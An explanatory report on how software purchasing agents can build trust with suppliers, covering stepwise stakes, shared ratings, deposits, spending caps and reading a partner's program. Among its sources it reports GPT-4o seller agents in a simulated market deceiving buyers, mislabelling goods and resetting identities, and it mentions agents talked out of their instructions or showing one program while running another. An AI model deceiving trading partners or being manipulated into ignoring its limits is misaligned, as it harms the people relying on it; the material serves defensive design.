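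More direct evidence would come from cases in which the partner did not cheat, even though it could have gained a lot and had reason to think nobody would notice. Suppose exploiters cheat in half of all such cases. Seven of these tasks without cheating would reduce their share from 11% to about 0.1%, which no number of small tasks can do. But somebody has to take the risk of those seven tasks, and the next section considers whether raising the stakes step by step can reduce it.

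A record of kept promises may carry over between tasks better than a record of particular actions. In *A reputation for honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) analyse a player that privately learns how its payoffs have changed, announces what it intends to do, and builds a reputation for doing it. A supplier could earn such a reputation by warning buyers when it can't deliver the grade they ordered, even if its deliveries varied. The buyer would still need to know whether keeping those promises had ever been expensive.

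With software, the buyer may be able to look for evidence in the design. If a supplier's agent never receives the value of an order and can't infer it, it can't choose to cheat only on large ones. An engineer might also read the program and find that no rule depends on value. That is harder with an agent built on a language model because, as Perret and colleagues warned, its reasons may not be readable in its internals. Either way, the buyer also needs to know that the program that built the record is the one handling the large order, because an operator can replace it between deliveries and keep the name.

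## Does starting small and raising the stakes build dependable trust?

Gradualism means starting a relationship at small stakes and raising them after each success. A purchasing agent can only find out whether a supplier will resist a large temptation by offering it one, but the agent can start with an amount it can afford to lose. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, give the example of microcredit lenders, which make larger loans to borrowers who have repaid small ones. The hope is that impatient cheats will take the money early, while there is little to take, so that most partners who reach high stakes are honest.

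### A four-step ladder

Suppose the purchasing agent pays in advance and orders $100 worth of bolts, then $400, then $800, then $1,000 in every later round. Buyer and supplier each earn 20% of the price as profit on each honest order. A supplier that cheats keeps the whole payment, ships nothing and never gets another order. As before, δ is what a dollar in the next round is worth to the supplier compared with a dollar now.

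Cheating on the $100 order earns the supplier $100. Delivering it and cheating on the next one earns $20 + δ × $400, which is more if δ is above 0.2. The same comparison gives a threshold of 0.4 at the $400 order and 0.64 at the $800 order. Once orders stop growing, a supplier with δ above 0.8 earns more by delivering every order than by cheating.

The table follows 100 suppliers. Ten fall into each of the four lower bands of δ, and the other 60 never cheat, because they are either very patient or honest by character.

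| Order | Suppliers that cheat here | Buyer's loss to cheats | Buyer's profit from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 with δ below 0.2 | $1,000 | $1,800 |
| $400 | 10 with δ from 0.2 to 0.4 | $4,000 | $6,400 |
| $800 | 10 with δ from 0.4 to 0.64 | $8,000 | $11,200 |
| $1,000 | 10 with δ from 0.64 to 0.8 | $10,000 | $12,000 |

Over four rounds, the buyer loses $23,000 and earns $31,400, a net gain of $8,400. If it had ordered $1,000 worth from every supplier from the start, the 40 cheats would have taken $40,000 in the first round. But the 60 honest suppliers would have brought in $48,000 over the same four rounds, for a net gain of $8,000. Starting small prevents $17,000 in losses but gives up $16,600 in profit, so it hardly matters which method the buyer chooses.

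Whether the ladder does better than ordering at once depends on how many cheats there are. With five in each band, ordering $1,000 worth at once earns $44,000 and the ladder earns $27,200. With 15 in each band, ordering at once loses $28,000 and the ladder loses $10,400.

The size of each increase determines which suppliers cheat early. If every order doubled until it reached the top, all the cheats with δ above 0.4 would wait for the top. To make a supplier with δ = 0.75 cheat early, the buyer could raise each order by no more than about 7%, and going from $10 to $1,000 would then take 72 increases. Smaller increases expose cheats who are more patient, but they also keep honest suppliers on small orders for longer.

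Raising the stakes, however gradually, does not expose an exploiter that wants something available only at the highest level, such as the blueprints a factory shares with its main supplier. It also doesn't help against a supplier that reaches that level honestly and then decides to close its business.

The buyer may also find it hard to keep to its plan. After the $400 order, three quarters of the remaining suppliers are honest, so the buyer might reasonably skip the $800 order and go straight to $1,000. But suppliers that expect this have more reason to delay cheating. Those with δ between 0.32 and 0.4, which would have cheated on the $400 order, now deliver it and cheat on the $1,000 order.

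*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) studies partners who can revise their plans in this way. They choose the stakes together, and neither knows whether the other intends to cooperate or betray. In the bolt trade, the supplier might ship nothing, and the buyer might refuse to pay. Watson shows that only one equilibrium satisfies a strong condition on renegotiation, and in it the partners start small. The stakes rise faster and cheats reveal themselves sooner than when only one side is unsure of the other.

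In a companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson looks at the best outcomes the partners could achieve. In these too, the partners generally start small and cheats reveal themselves quickly. Two well-meaning partners can establish cooperation however pessimistic they are about each other at first. This is a strong argument for starting small when the alternative is no trade at all, but it doesn't show that starting small is better than trusting fully at once when most partners are honest.

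### Good behaviour that reveals little

Baghirov and Giritligil (2021), in *Gradualism in a principal-agent interaction*, model an employer facing an agent that is probably bad. The relationship lasts at most three rounds. In each round, the employer decides whether to hire the agent, and a computer picks green or blue at random. The agent sees the computer's pick, then names a colour. The employer earns 10 points if the agent names the right colour and loses 20 if it doesn't. A good agent has the same payoffs as the employer, but only one agent in ten is good. A bad agent gains 10 by naming blue and loses 20 by naming green, whatever the computer picked.

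When blue comes up, both kinds of agent name blue and the employer learns nothing. When green comes up, a bad agent can either betray the employer or look good, which leaves it 30 points worse off in that round. Betraying the employer in the next round is worth 10 points at the same stakes. If the stakes triple, it is worth 30 points and the agent breaks even. Baghirov and Giritligil show that tripling the stakes each round is the employer's best schedule under these payoffs.

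They tested four schedules online, each in one session of 20 people who played 15 games with changing partners. The table shows how often bad agents correctly named green in the first round. The last column gives the probability, calculated with Bayes' rule, that an agent that did so was good.

| Stakes in the three rounds | Bad agents that behaved well in round one | Chance that a well-behaved agent is good |
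|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 10% | 53% |
| 1, 2, 4 | 32% | 26% |
| 1, 3, 9 | 49% | 18% |
| 1, 4, 16 | 81% | 12% |

Bad agents behaved better when the stakes started smaller, and good behaviour then revealed less about whether an agent was good. With the steepest schedule, a good first round barely raised the probability that an agent was good above the initial 10%. In the last round, when looking good could no longer benefit them, no bad agent named green under any schedule.

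The theory predicts the same weakness. If the stakes triple and both sides play as predicted, an agent hired for the last round after correctly naming green twice is still twice as likely to be bad as good. The employer can expect to earn 8.5 points out of a possible 130. By the model's formulas, it earns all of them in the first round and breaks even on average in the other two. The employer therefore profits from gradualism because bad agents behave well while the stakes are small.

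The experiment gives less clear evidence on whether employers earned more by starting small. Baghirov and Giritligil simulated about 1,000 games per schedule from the players' choices. Employers earned significantly more with two of the rising schedules than with equal stakes, but not with the tripling schedule that theory recommends. When the researchers left out people with extreme attitudes to risk, employers earned more with all three rising schedules than with equal stakes, though the evidence for the tripling schedule was weak.

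Employers also made poor use of what they learned. In about 65% of cases, they rehired an agent that had just named blue when the computer picked green, which only a bad agent would do. Some seem to have thought that green was unlikely to come up twice in a row, so the next pick would be blue and even a bad agent would be right. Starting small and raising the stakes protects a buyer only if the buyer stops raising them after a betrayal.

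### Gradual trust against all-or-nothing trust

Kartal and colleagues compared gradualism with trusting fully from the start. In their version of the trust game, a sender chooses no, low, medium or high trust in each round, and the receiver then reciprocates or keeps the money. The table shows the points each player earns in the baseline version, with the sender's first.

| Sender's choice | Receiver returns trust | Receiver keeps the money |
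|---|---|---|
| No trust | 24 and 15 | 24 and 15 |
| Low trust | 32 and 22 | 20 and 42 |
| Medium trust | 44 and 36 | 12 and 72 |
| High trust | 56 and 42 | 0 and 80 |

In an all-or-nothing version of the same game, senders could choose only no trust or high trust. After each round there was a 75% chance of another, so a pair played four rounds on average before changing partners. The researchers made receivers impatient by cutting their payoffs by a third each round. In every session, the players knew that one of the eight receivers was a program that always returned trust. The 684 participants, all students in Vienna or Konstanz, each played only one version.

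Never trusting earns the sender an average of 96 points per partner. High trust earns 224 with a trustworthy receiver and 72 with one that keeps the money at once, so high trust earns more on average if at least 16% of receivers are trustworthy. The program accounts for 12.5% of receivers, so only about 4% of the students need to be trustworthy as well.

Kartal and colleagues then made high trust less attractive in three ways. One version increased the sender's losses from betrayal, and another reduced its gains from returned trust. The harshest version combined the smaller gains with three more programs that always kept the money. The last two columns show how much of the possible joint gain from trust the pairs achieved, where 0% is what they would earn with no trust and 100% is what they would earn with high trust returned in every round.

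| Version | Students who must be trustworthy for immediate high trust to pay | Gradual trust | All-or-nothing trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4% | 33% | 46% |
| Larger losses from betrayal | 15% | 27% | 31% |
| Smaller gains from returned trust | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| Smaller gains, three programs that always keep the money | 42% | 13% | 1% |

Gradual trust did significantly better only in the harshest version, where most senders without a gradual option refused to trust at all. In the baseline it did significantly worse, and in the other two versions the differences could have been due to chance. This matches the ladder, which was worthwhile when there were many cheats and wasteful when there were few.

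Between 54% and 69% of senders, depending on the version, opened with low trust. Those who followed the gradual strategies that theory predicts earned the most on average, and those who chose high trust until the receiver kept the money earned the least. An individual sender can therefore be right to start small even in a market where total earnings would be higher if nobody could start small.

Receivers bore most of the loss in the baseline, earning much less under gradual trust. Senders' earnings didn't differ significantly between the two games in the first three versions. In the harshest version, gradual senders did better than all-or-nothing senders but still earned about 0.5% less than they would have by never trusting. A purchasing agent designed only to maximize its own profit therefore has little to lose by starting small, though in a market full of cheats it may only break even.

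Testing a partner may also make it less trustworthy. Receivers who were given high trust immediately tended to return it more often in the all-or-nothing game than in the gradual one. Kartal and colleagues suggest that a well-meaning person takes being tested as a sign that the sender expects betrayal, or that a selfish person learns from it to think strategically. Only the second explanation would obviously apply to software. If stakes rise gradually, an agent that learns from its earnings could discover that it earns more by behaving well first and cheating later.

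The receivers' impatience also made gradualism look safer than it may be elsewhere. A dollar in the next round was worth only half as much to them as one now, so a selfish receiver does best to keep the money at medium trust, before the sender reaches high trust. By the payoffs in the table, a receiver with δ between about 0.55 and 0.58 would return money at medium trust and then keep it at high trust. A more patient one would stay honest, because the game has no known last round. That range is narrow partly because keeping the money earns 72 at medium trust and only 80 at high trust. In the ladder of bolt orders, the range was wider, from 0.64 to 0.8.

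### Who should set the stakes?

A buyer that sets the stakes usually prefers to start small. *Managing Reputation Incentives* (Nicat, 2022) shows that the agent it hires would rather start large and let the stakes fall. The agent knows what the buyer wants and has nothing to learn by waiting, so it prefers to do the most valuable work while it is sure of the job. Good and bad agents both have this preference, so a supplier that asks for a large first order is not necessarily planning to cheat.

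Good agents also have a more respectable reason to start large. In Nicat's model, the employer sees what the agent did but not whether it was right. When later decisions matter a lot, a good agent may do what looks good instead of what is right. For example, an honest supplier's agent might know that its own company's expensive steel is the best choice for a job, but recommend a rival's to avoid appearing greedy. A long run of small decisions can therefore lead an honest agent to give the buyer worse advice. Nicat finds that an employer still does best to start small when the agent is probably a cheat.

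When two partners set the stakes together, moderate increases seem to work best. In *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018), students played a prisoner's dilemma twice with the same partner. Each player had ten tokens for the two rounds. In each round, a player either kept that round's tokens or gave them to the partner, who received three times as many. Before each game, both players proposed how to divide the tokens between the rounds, and the computer used one of the proposals without revealing whose it was.

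Pairs earned the most when they played for four tokens in the first round and six in the second. Andreoni and Samuelson had found almost the same optimum in a 2006 experiment in which the computer set the division. Curves fitted to the later games in the two experiments put the best share for the second round at 62% and 67%, so the stakes should rise by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2. If the second round is worth much more than that, even people who intend to defect will cooperate in the first. Cooperation in the first round is then weak evidence of what they will do in the second, when the temptation to defect is larger.

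Players learned to start small on their own, and they earned more from near-optimal divisions of the stakes when they had chosen them than when the computer imposed them. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that recognising each other's strategic understanding may have helped, but they leave this open. The experiment measures how much cooperation raising the stakes produces, not whether a player can identify a cheat before the last round, and some players who cooperated for four tokens still defected for six.

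### Language models and larger sums

The money in experiments with language models is imaginary, so researchers have varied the stakes more widely than they could afford to with people. Buyl and colleagues, whose work on persuasion came up earlier, also asked models to invest up to $10, $1,000 or $100,000. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and collected the answers in July 2025. Both agents in a pair always ran on the same model.

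The researchers tried to build trust between the agents in 24 ways. In some, the partner made small talk for three rounds, with instructions to use humour or give compliments, for example. In others, the researchers inserted a ready-made conversation into the agent's history, such as one between two friends planning a podcast. They also told some agents that the partner was a long-time collaborator or a mentor, with or without small talk. None of this gave the agent evidence that its partner had kept a promise when money was at stake.

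Afterwards, they measured trust with a questionnaire, investment games and attempts at persuasion. The questionnaire came from research on couples. One of its 18 questions asked whether the agent felt secure in unknown situations because its partner would never let it down. After small talk, GPT-4o expressed much more of this kind of faith and Gemini also rated its partner as more predictable, while DeepSeek's answers barely changed. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the models were mostly giving agreeable answers.

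The investment test had 12 games, each played at all three budgets. The table shows the average scores before any attempt to build trust. A score of 100% means investing the whole budget, or choosing to cooperate, in every game.

| Model | Up to $10 | Up to $1,000 | Up to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 79% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58% | 42% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 65% | 75% |

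Gemini became clearly more cautious as the sums grew, GPT-4o slightly so, and DeepSeek risked $100,000 as readily as $10. These differences are less precise than they look because the researchers recorded only one answer to each game at each budget. GPT-4o's eight-point fall is equivalent to completely reversing its answer in one of the 12 games. The games also mix trust with generosity. One is a request for money with nothing promised in return, and a careful purchasing agent should score zero on it.

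Attempts to build trust raised investment mainly for Gemini, which had the most room to increase it, and made little difference to GPT-4o. At higher stakes, DeepSeek invested significantly less after such attempts, which Buyl and colleagues interpret as growing distrust. If so, the reaction was sensible, because small talk from a stranger followed by a request for $100,000 closely resembles a scam.

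Whatever raised one questionnaire score tended to raise the others, and the same was true within the investment games and within the two persuasion tests. But the questionnaire predicted behaviour poorly, and the investment and persuasion results also differed from each other. Combining small talk with a description of the relationship was the most effective way to change an agent's opinion but the least effective way to make it invest. The owner of a purchasing agent therefore can't predict how much money the agent will entrust to a supplier from what it says about that supplier or how easily the supplier persuades it.

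The study varies the stakes across separate games instead of raising them within one relationship. The agent answers a single question about money and never learns whether the partner repaid it. The results therefore show how these three models, which developers have since replaced, treated large sums offered by a friendly stranger, but not whether repayment of $10 would make a model willing to risk $1,000.

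An experiment could test this by pairing each agent with a partner programmed to repay every sum except the last. For one group, the budget would rise from $10 to $100,000. A second group would play the same number of rounds at a constant $10 before getting the $100,000 offer, and a third would get that offer immediately. If the first group invested more of the $100,000 than the second, its agents would be treating repayment of larger sums as stronger evidence that the partner can be trusted. They would also lose the most, because the partner doesn't repay the final sum.

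## What can agents use in place of unconditional trust?

Raising the stakes gradually doesn't stop a patient exploiter, because the buyer eventually places a full-sized order and relies on the supplier to deliver. A buyer has other ways to skip most checks and still limit its losses. It can ask other buyers about the supplier, require a deposit that the supplier forfeits by cheating, cap its own exposure, accept goods now and dispute them later, or read the supplier's program before dealing with it. Each still requires trusting someone or something, such as the other buyers or whoever holds the deposit.

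### Asking other agents

Sen (2002), in *Believing others*, simulated 100 agents that each had to deliver 500 packages from a central depot. An agent could often carry someone else's package along with its own for less than a separate trip would have cost. Selfish agents asked for such help but never gave it. The others, called helpers here, agreed to a request with probability

1/(1 + e^((c − k − B)/0.75))

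where c is the extra cost of the trip and k is roughly how much the helper will risk on a stranger. B is what the asking agent has saved the helper so far, minus what the helper has spent on it. In Sen's more generous setting, k was about 8. A helper would then almost certainly spend 2 units on a stranger, but once it had spent 6 units and received nothing, it would agree only half the time.

A selfish agent could take about that much from every helper in turn, and selfish agents did better than helpers whatever their share of the group. With k at about 2, helpers did better unless about 80% or more of the group was selfish. But when few agents were selfish, this caution left everyone worse off.

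Sen then let helpers add up the balances that all the other agents reported. Helpers now began refusing a selfish agent after it had taken about 6 units from the whole group, instead of 6 from each helper. This sharply reduced what selfish agents could gain, because helpers could learn from each other's bad experiences.

It also gave selfish agents a reason to lie. Some reported that agents who had helped them were unhelpful, and once these liars made up more than about half the group, the helpers stopped helping one another. When the liars also praised each other, they only had to make up about 20% of the group to overwhelm the helpers. Each reported a balance of 10 for every other selfish agent, so with 20 liars, each received 190 units of false credit from the other 19. The helpers together then had to lose nearly 200 units to a liar before they became reluctant to help it. They ended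 up doing about 75% more work than if they had never cooperated.

In Sen's remedy, each helper counted only the reports of agents that had helped it more than it had helped them. When half the group were colluding liars, helpers then needed an average of 1,630 units of time and the liars 1,944, compared with about 2,000 for an agent working alone. The remedy was less effective when agents had fewer than about 100 deliveries each, because helpers need time to learn whose reports to believe. It failed in a group of 500, where each selfish agent could exploit many helpers a little.

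This approach assumes that helpful agents report honestly. Sen notes that an agent might criticise a good partner to keep that partner for itself. Exploiters could also get their reports counted by helping with small jobs, then vouch for one another before a large one. The simulation excludes this tactic because its agents never change strategy.

### Ratings in a public registry

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a specification for public registries where software agents can list themselves and receive ratings. The registries run on blockchains, which are shared records that no single company controls. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed every listing and rating on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 to 13 May. It found more than 173,000 registered agents, but only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed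 a service.

Anyone can rate an agent without having dealt with it. Owners can't rate their own agents directly, but they can do so from a second account. The median cost of faking or destroying a reputation was between $0.0027 and $0.055. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as coordinated fake accounts, though these flags are inferences and may include some honest reviewers. After they discarded the flagged ratings, 16% of rated agents on one blockchain had no valid ratings left, as did 78% and 87% on the other two.

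One false rating can change an average completely. The most-rated agent averaged 99.9 over 1,552 ratings, but the registry would accept a single rating of about −155,000, which would bring that average down to zero. The ratings also mix scores out of 5, scores out of 100 and dollars of revenue, so an average may be meaningless even if every reviewer is honest.

The specification warns against averaging everyone's ratings. Users are supposed to choose which reviewers to count, much as Sen's helpers did, but Xiong and colleagues report that the services meant to assess reviewers don't exist yet. A new purchasing agent can't easily make that choice because it has no past partners to consult.

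An honest rating must also be relevant to the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes an agent's public record from the threshold a particular job requires, and warns that agents can improve their records by accepting only simple, low-risk work. Sellers can similarly build up their ratings through cheap sales.

### Deposits that a cheat forfeits

A third party can hold a deposit from the supplier and pay it to the buyer if the buyer proves that the supplier cheated. On the $1,000 prepaid order from the last section, the supplier earns $200 by delivering and $1,000 by shipping nothing, so it gains $800 more by cheating. A deposit of more than $800 removes that gain if the buyer can always prove the cheating. If the buyer can prove it only half the time, the deposit has to exceed $1,600. At 10% interest a year, tying up $1,600 for 30 days costs the supplier about $13.

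A deposit works even on a supplier's last order before it closes, when a good reputation is no longer worth anything to it. The buyer also doesn't have to collect a penalty afterward, since a supplier that cheats and returns under a new name has already lost the money.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested deposits in a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. The researchers fixed the prices, and sellers chose the quality of each product and how to advertise it. The researchers ran each version of the market five times.

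| Product | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, advertised as high | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, advertised as low | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality, advertised as high | $6 | −$4 |

Buyers learned the true quality after paying, then rated the seller thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A seller could erase its bad ratings by re-entering the market.

In every round, the researchers asked each seller about five ways to exploit the rating system and kept the questions out of its memory. All the sellers said they would switch to low quality if the current round were the last. In 63% of answers, they said they would reset their identity if they had many bad reviews, and in 43% they said they would exploit buyers before any ratings existed. They less often said they would cut prices to build a reputation quickly (23%) or cheat while ratings were delayed (16%).

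These questions were leading and allowed only two answers. In the one about resetting an identity, the seller was told it had already committed fraud, and the one about cutting prices described something sellers couldn't do. The sellers' actions are better evidence. They reset their identities about 11 times per run and offered about 132 low-quality products as high-quality ones, 26% of everything they listed.

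In another version of the market, a seller could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit, which Lei and colleagues call a warrant. A buyer that received low quality could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the $8, which left the seller with a net loss of $2. The table shows the averages per run.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
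| Honest high-quality sales | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Honest low-quality sales | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Deceptive sales fell from 13% to 3% of the total. The sellers' written reasoning turned more towards deception in the last three rounds with ratings alone, but not with warrants. Lei and colleagues took the warrant design from an earlier experiment by Mehta and colleagues, in which warrants also reduced cheating by language-model sellers when the buyers were people.

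The size of the effect is uncertain. Deceptive sales varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 21.5 under ratings alone. The 45.8 is also far below the 132 deceptive listings that Lei and colleagues report elsewhere for a ratings-only market, and they don't explain the difference.

The comparison is also unfair to reputation, because buyers bought everything offered under every condition, so bad ratings never lost a seller any business. A seller interested only in profit would have sold only mislabelled goods, which would have meant 900 deceptive sales per run instead of 46. The sellers were told that a higher rating might attract more buyers, which may have kept them more honest than their payoffs justified.

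The increase in sales must have come from sellers listing more, since buyers always bought everything. Sellers spent about 64% of their production budgets with ratings alone and 92% with warrants. Lei and colleagues suggest instead that sales rose because buyers found warranted claims more credible.

The reported profits and gains are exactly what the two sides would have earned if no seller had ever lost a deposit. Perhaps sellers put no deposit on the 14 deceptive sales, or buyers didn't challenge them, or the totals leave out forfeited deposits. If sellers put deposits only on honest products, the threat of losing a deposit changed their behaviour without anyone having to carry it out. In that case, buyers also shouldn't have bought products advertised as high-quality without a warrant, since a seller that can sell without a deposit can still cheat safely.

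In further runs, sellers could talk to one another, and the researchers posted messages in the sellers' channel about rising fees, a price war or an urgent loan payment. With ratings alone, these runs had only 7 to 10 deceptive sales each. Warrants cut this to none under the fee message and one under the loan message, but only from about ten to eight under the price-war message. Lei and colleagues attribute this last result to squeezed profit margins, but prices were fixed, so the message changed no payoffs. With ratings alone, deceptive sales had fallen from 45.8 to 10 or fewer, which suggests that the messages, or the chance to talk, reduced deception at least as much as warrants did.

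The simulation recorded each product's true quality, so it could settle every dispute correctly. In the bolt trade, a buyer might swap good bolts for bad ones and claim the deposit, so both sides have to trust whoever holds the money and judges the claim. Deposits can also exclude honest sellers with little cash. TruthMarketTwin's sellers had $18 a round for production. If that budget had also had to cover the $8 deposit, a seller could have made only one warranted high-quality product, at a production cost of $4, and three low-quality ones with the rest, for a profit of $7. Selling nine low-quality products, honestly described, would have earned $9.

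A deposit also makes honest mistakes more expensive if the supplier loses it over any bad batch. With one bad batch in 50 and a $1,600 deposit, an honest supplier would lose an average of $32 per order and would probably add this to its price.

### Accepting now and challenging later

Buyers in TruthMarketTwin accepted products without testing them and could dispute them afterwards. A purchasing agent could do the same by accepting a batch while a third party holds the payment or a deposit for, say, 30 days. If the buyer doesn't object by then, the supplier gets the money. An honest supplier has to wait for the money, but nobody pays for a test unless the buyer suspects a fault.

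The buyers in the simulation learned the true quality for free. Suppose they could learn it only by making a challenge, which costs $1 and wins the $8 deposit if the product is fake. Challenging would be worthwhile only if more than one in eight warranted products were fake, and sellers would gain by cheating if buyers challenged fewer than one in four. Some cheating would therefore persist, as in the inspection game, at a rate of one in eight. In that game a higher penalty didn't reduce cheating, because the buyer gained nothing from the penalty. Here the buyer collects the deposit, so raising it to $80 would cut the rate to one in 80. A larger deposit would also give dishonest buyers more reason to make false claims.

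The right to challenge is useful only if faults appear before the challenge period ends. A 30-day period doesn't protect a buyer from cheap steel that breaks after a year. The right also doesn't help when the buyer can't undo the harm, as when a crane collapses or a partner learns a password, so bolts for a crane still need testing before use.

### Bonuses for honest partners

A buyer could pay a bonus for honesty instead of penalising betrayal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this idea in *Offer of a reward does not always promote trust in spatial games*, using 90,000 simulated players on a grid. Investors could keep one unit or hand it to a neighbour, who received three units and could keep them all or return a fixed share. Investors could also pay a little extra to reward neighbours who returned that share. Players copied others in the same role who were earning more.

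When the fixed share was 60%, returning it cost a neighbour 1.8 units. Trust was highest with a bonus of 2, which was just enough to make returning the share worthwhile, and every investor offered it. When the bonus was 6, only about 63% of neighbours returned the share, and with larger bonuses some investors stopped investing. Investors who offered no bonus earned more than those who did, so they spread, and the neighbours around them went back to keeping the money. Reducing what the bonus cost investors also didn't always increase trust. When the fixed share was half, trust was highest when the bonus cost the investor nearly 0.5, the most an investor could pay and still profit from investing.

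The simulation wasn't about AI agents. Zhang and colleagues also found that bonuses couldn't prevent trust from collapsing if anyone could meet anyone. Bolt buyers could free-ride too, if only some pay the bonus and a supplier treats them all alike. Bonuses are also expensive. To match the supplier's $800 gain from cheating on a $1,000 order, the buyer would have to pay four times its own $200 profit. A deposit costs the buyer nothing directly, because an honest supplier gets it back.

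### Capping what an agent may do

A cap limits losses from both mistakes and betrayals. Suppose the purchasing agent may prepay at most $1,000 for any order, and at most $2,000 across all undelivered orders from new suppliers. It can then lose at most $2,000 in prepayments to new suppliers at any time. Without the overall limit, an operator with 20 copies of its supplier agent could collect $1,000 through each and disappear with $20,000.

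Caps also reduce the incentive to cheat. A self-interested supplier that would cheat for $5,000 but not for $1,000 stays honest if it can't gain more than $1,000 from any order. They make deposits easier to set too, because the largest permitted order determines how big the deposit has to be.

The main drawback is that the agent turns down some good deals or has to interrupt a person for approval. A separate program has to enforce the limit, because a persuasive supplier might talk the purchasing agent into ignoring its own instructions. The factory then relies on that program and on whoever can change its settings.

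A spending limit doesn't prevent serious damage, since $100 worth of bad bolts can bring down a crane. The factory also needs to restrict where it uses the bolts, for example by using a new supplier's bolts only for shelving. Similarly, an agent without access to an account password can't reveal it, however much it trusts its partner. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests adjusting an agent's authority according to trust, but a partner that earns more authority also has more to gain from a betrayal.

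### Reading a partner's program

Software agents, unlike people, can show each other their programs. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. For a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player could submit the program "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect."

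With the payoffs used earlier, two owners who both submit this program earn 1 each. An owner who submits a different program faces defection and earns at most 0, so neither gains by switching. They can cooperate without a record, a deposit or any prospect of future trade.

Comparing two programs takes almost no computation, but the rule is fragile. Two programs that both follow the rule but differ by one space would defect against each other. A buyer and a supplier also do different jobs, so they would first have to agree on a single program with instructions for both roles. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because if both owners submit programs that always defect, neither gains by switching alone. Tennenholtz's result therefore shows that agents can cooperate but doesn't guarantee that they will.

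A more flexible program could try to predict whether its partner will cooperate, even if the two programs differ. This is difficult, especially when the partner runs on a language model. An agent that shows its program can also reveal secrets, such as the highest price the purchasing agent may pay.

A more basic objection is that the program shown may not be the one that runs. A supplier could display an honest program and let a dishonest one handle the orders. To prevent this, the two sides could have a third party run both programs, or use a processor that certifies which program it is running. ERC-8004 allows for such processors and for cryptographic proofs of a computation. The buyer must then trust the third party, the processor's maker or the proof system. Certifying the program also doesn't guarantee that the steel delivered matches the quality report.

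People who discuss the future of AI disagree about whether such methods would let AI systems coordinate easily. Optimists think AI systems would judge more accurately how far to trust each other, because software can share its code and an exact record of its past, whereas people have to rely on stories and faulty memories. They add that AI systems might simulate one another, state their preferences precisely and calculate how confident they should be in a partner.

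Sceptics reply that accurate trust may not lead to more cooperation, because AI systems may lack people's bias towards trusting and working together. If each system can tell exactly how far to rely on the others, it might find few partners worth having. Optimists answer that working alone among potential competitors has rarely been a good strategy in human history. Sceptics also argue that if a system believes whatever code it sees, another can exploit it by choosing what to show. If a system always shows its real code, a partner may be able to exploit it by searching the code for weaknesses.

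Some expect systems to form groups whose members trust each other more than they trust outsiders. This seems the most plausible outcome for the near future, because a company that runs all the agents in a group can verify which programs they use, but a factory dealing with an unknown supplier usually can't.

### What agent protocols require

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares protocols that agents use to find, talk to and pay one another, including Google's A2A and AP2. It distinguishes six bases for trust: brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. A claim is what an agent states about itself, and a brief is a statement that others can verify. Stakes correspond to the deposits described above, and constraints to the caps. Hu and Rong note that the trust assumptions behind these protocols have been little studied.

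In practice, the protocols require little evidence of trustworthiness. Xiong and colleagues point out that A2A and MCP (a widely used protocol for connecting agents to tools) define how parties communicate but leave trust to developers. ERC-8004 lets developers match protection to the stakes, from ordering a pizza to getting a medical diagnosis. But by mid-May 2026, its registry for independent checks of an agent's work wasn't running on any of the three blockchains. Agents there could look up ratings, but these cost a few cents or less to fake.

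The IETF's draft proposal *AGTP-TRUST* (2026) would link permissions to identity. Agents in its top tier could make financial transactions and delegate tasks to other agents. To qualify, an agent would have to pass one of three checks, such as proving its link to an internet domain or appearing in a public log. These checks help a buyer find out whom it is dealing with, but a patient exploiter with its own domain could still qualify.

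Deposits and insurance for agents are also at an early stage. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) describes most of the work on them as narrow protocols, proposals and prototypes. A factory that wants these protections in late 2026 will probably have to arrange many of them itself. The table compares its options.

| Arrangement | How it limits losses | Main cost | What the buyer must still trust | Where it fails |
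|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | One buyer's bad experience warns the others | Collecting and filtering reports | The reviewers it counts | Fake reviews, and exploiters that haven't cheated yet |
| Deposit or warrant | The supplier loses more by cheating than it gains | Tied-up money and disputes | Whoever holds the deposit and judges claims | Betrayals the buyer can't prove |
| Capped permissions | The agent can't spend or reveal more than its limit | Missed deals and requests for approval | The program that enforces the limit | Cheap goods that do expensive damage |
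| Acceptance with a right to challenge | The buyer can recover money after a bad delivery | Delayed payment for the supplier | Whoever judges the dispute | Harm that appears late or can't be undone |
| Reading the partner's program | The buyer can refuse to deal with a program that would cheat | Agreeing on a program and revealing its contents | That the program shown is the one that runs | Unreadable programs and faults in the goods |
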